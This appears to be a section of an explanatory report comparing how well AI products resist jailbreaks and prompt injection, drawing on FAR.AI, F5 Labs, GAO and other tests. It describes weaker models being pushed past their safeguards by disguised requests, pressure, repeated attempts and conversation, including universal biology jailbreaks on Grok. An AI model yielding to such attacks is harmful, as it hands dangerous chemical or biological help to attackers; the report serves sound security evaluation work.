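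An agent with a low attack success rate per attempt could still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. The same applies to the prompt injection success rates that developers publish in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A rate for one attempt with all safeguards on can't be compared with a rate for 100 attempts on the model without safeguards.

### Why some products do so much better than others

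The gap FAR.AI found between the best and worst products is too large to come only from details of the scoring. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost estimate, and the two models that withstood the attacks always stayed far ahead of Gemini, with Grok the cheapest to break. Random and expert combinations also exposed the same weak points in Grok and Gemini. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain.

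Other tests had similar results. The security company F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16 in its July 2026 security index, although the latest flagship models were much closer in capability. In August, F5 Labs added Claude Fable 5 at the top of the index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. General ability therefore can't explain most of the difference in security.

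How safe a product looks depends heavily on how it is tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did well against old attacks but failed almost completely against three simple ones. The Claude and GPT models resisted all of FAR.AI's fixed combinations, but GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of Claude and ChatGPT by talking to them. The products may have changed between the tests, so this doesn't prove that conversation works better, but a finding that a product resisted attack applies only to the attacks tested.

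It is harder to separate the effect of the models from that of their filters. When FAR.AI asked the models directly, all of them rated almost every chemical and explosives request as harmful, and without a jailbreak they refused nearly all of these requests. Failure to recognise harm is therefore probably not the main problem. The weaker products failed when an attack disguised the request or pressured the model to comply.

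The results for Grok are weak evidence that specific safeguards matter. The expert found ten combinations that were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. A general improvement in the model should have helped in more than one domain. A new biology filter could explain the pattern, but so could extra training on biological requests.

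CL Security Labs reports that attacks on a 405-billion-parameter model never succeeded through a provider's shared service, but succeeded 26.6% of the time when the same model ran on a dedicated server. It attributes the difference to the provider's filters. The site is little known, so these results need confirmation.

Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but both companies also trained their models to resist attacks during that time. Only a test of the same model with its filters on and off could show how much the filters and the training each contributed, and outsiders can rarely run one on a closed product. Artificial Analysis compares closed products that may have filters with open models that have none, so filters may explain part of any gap between them in its index.
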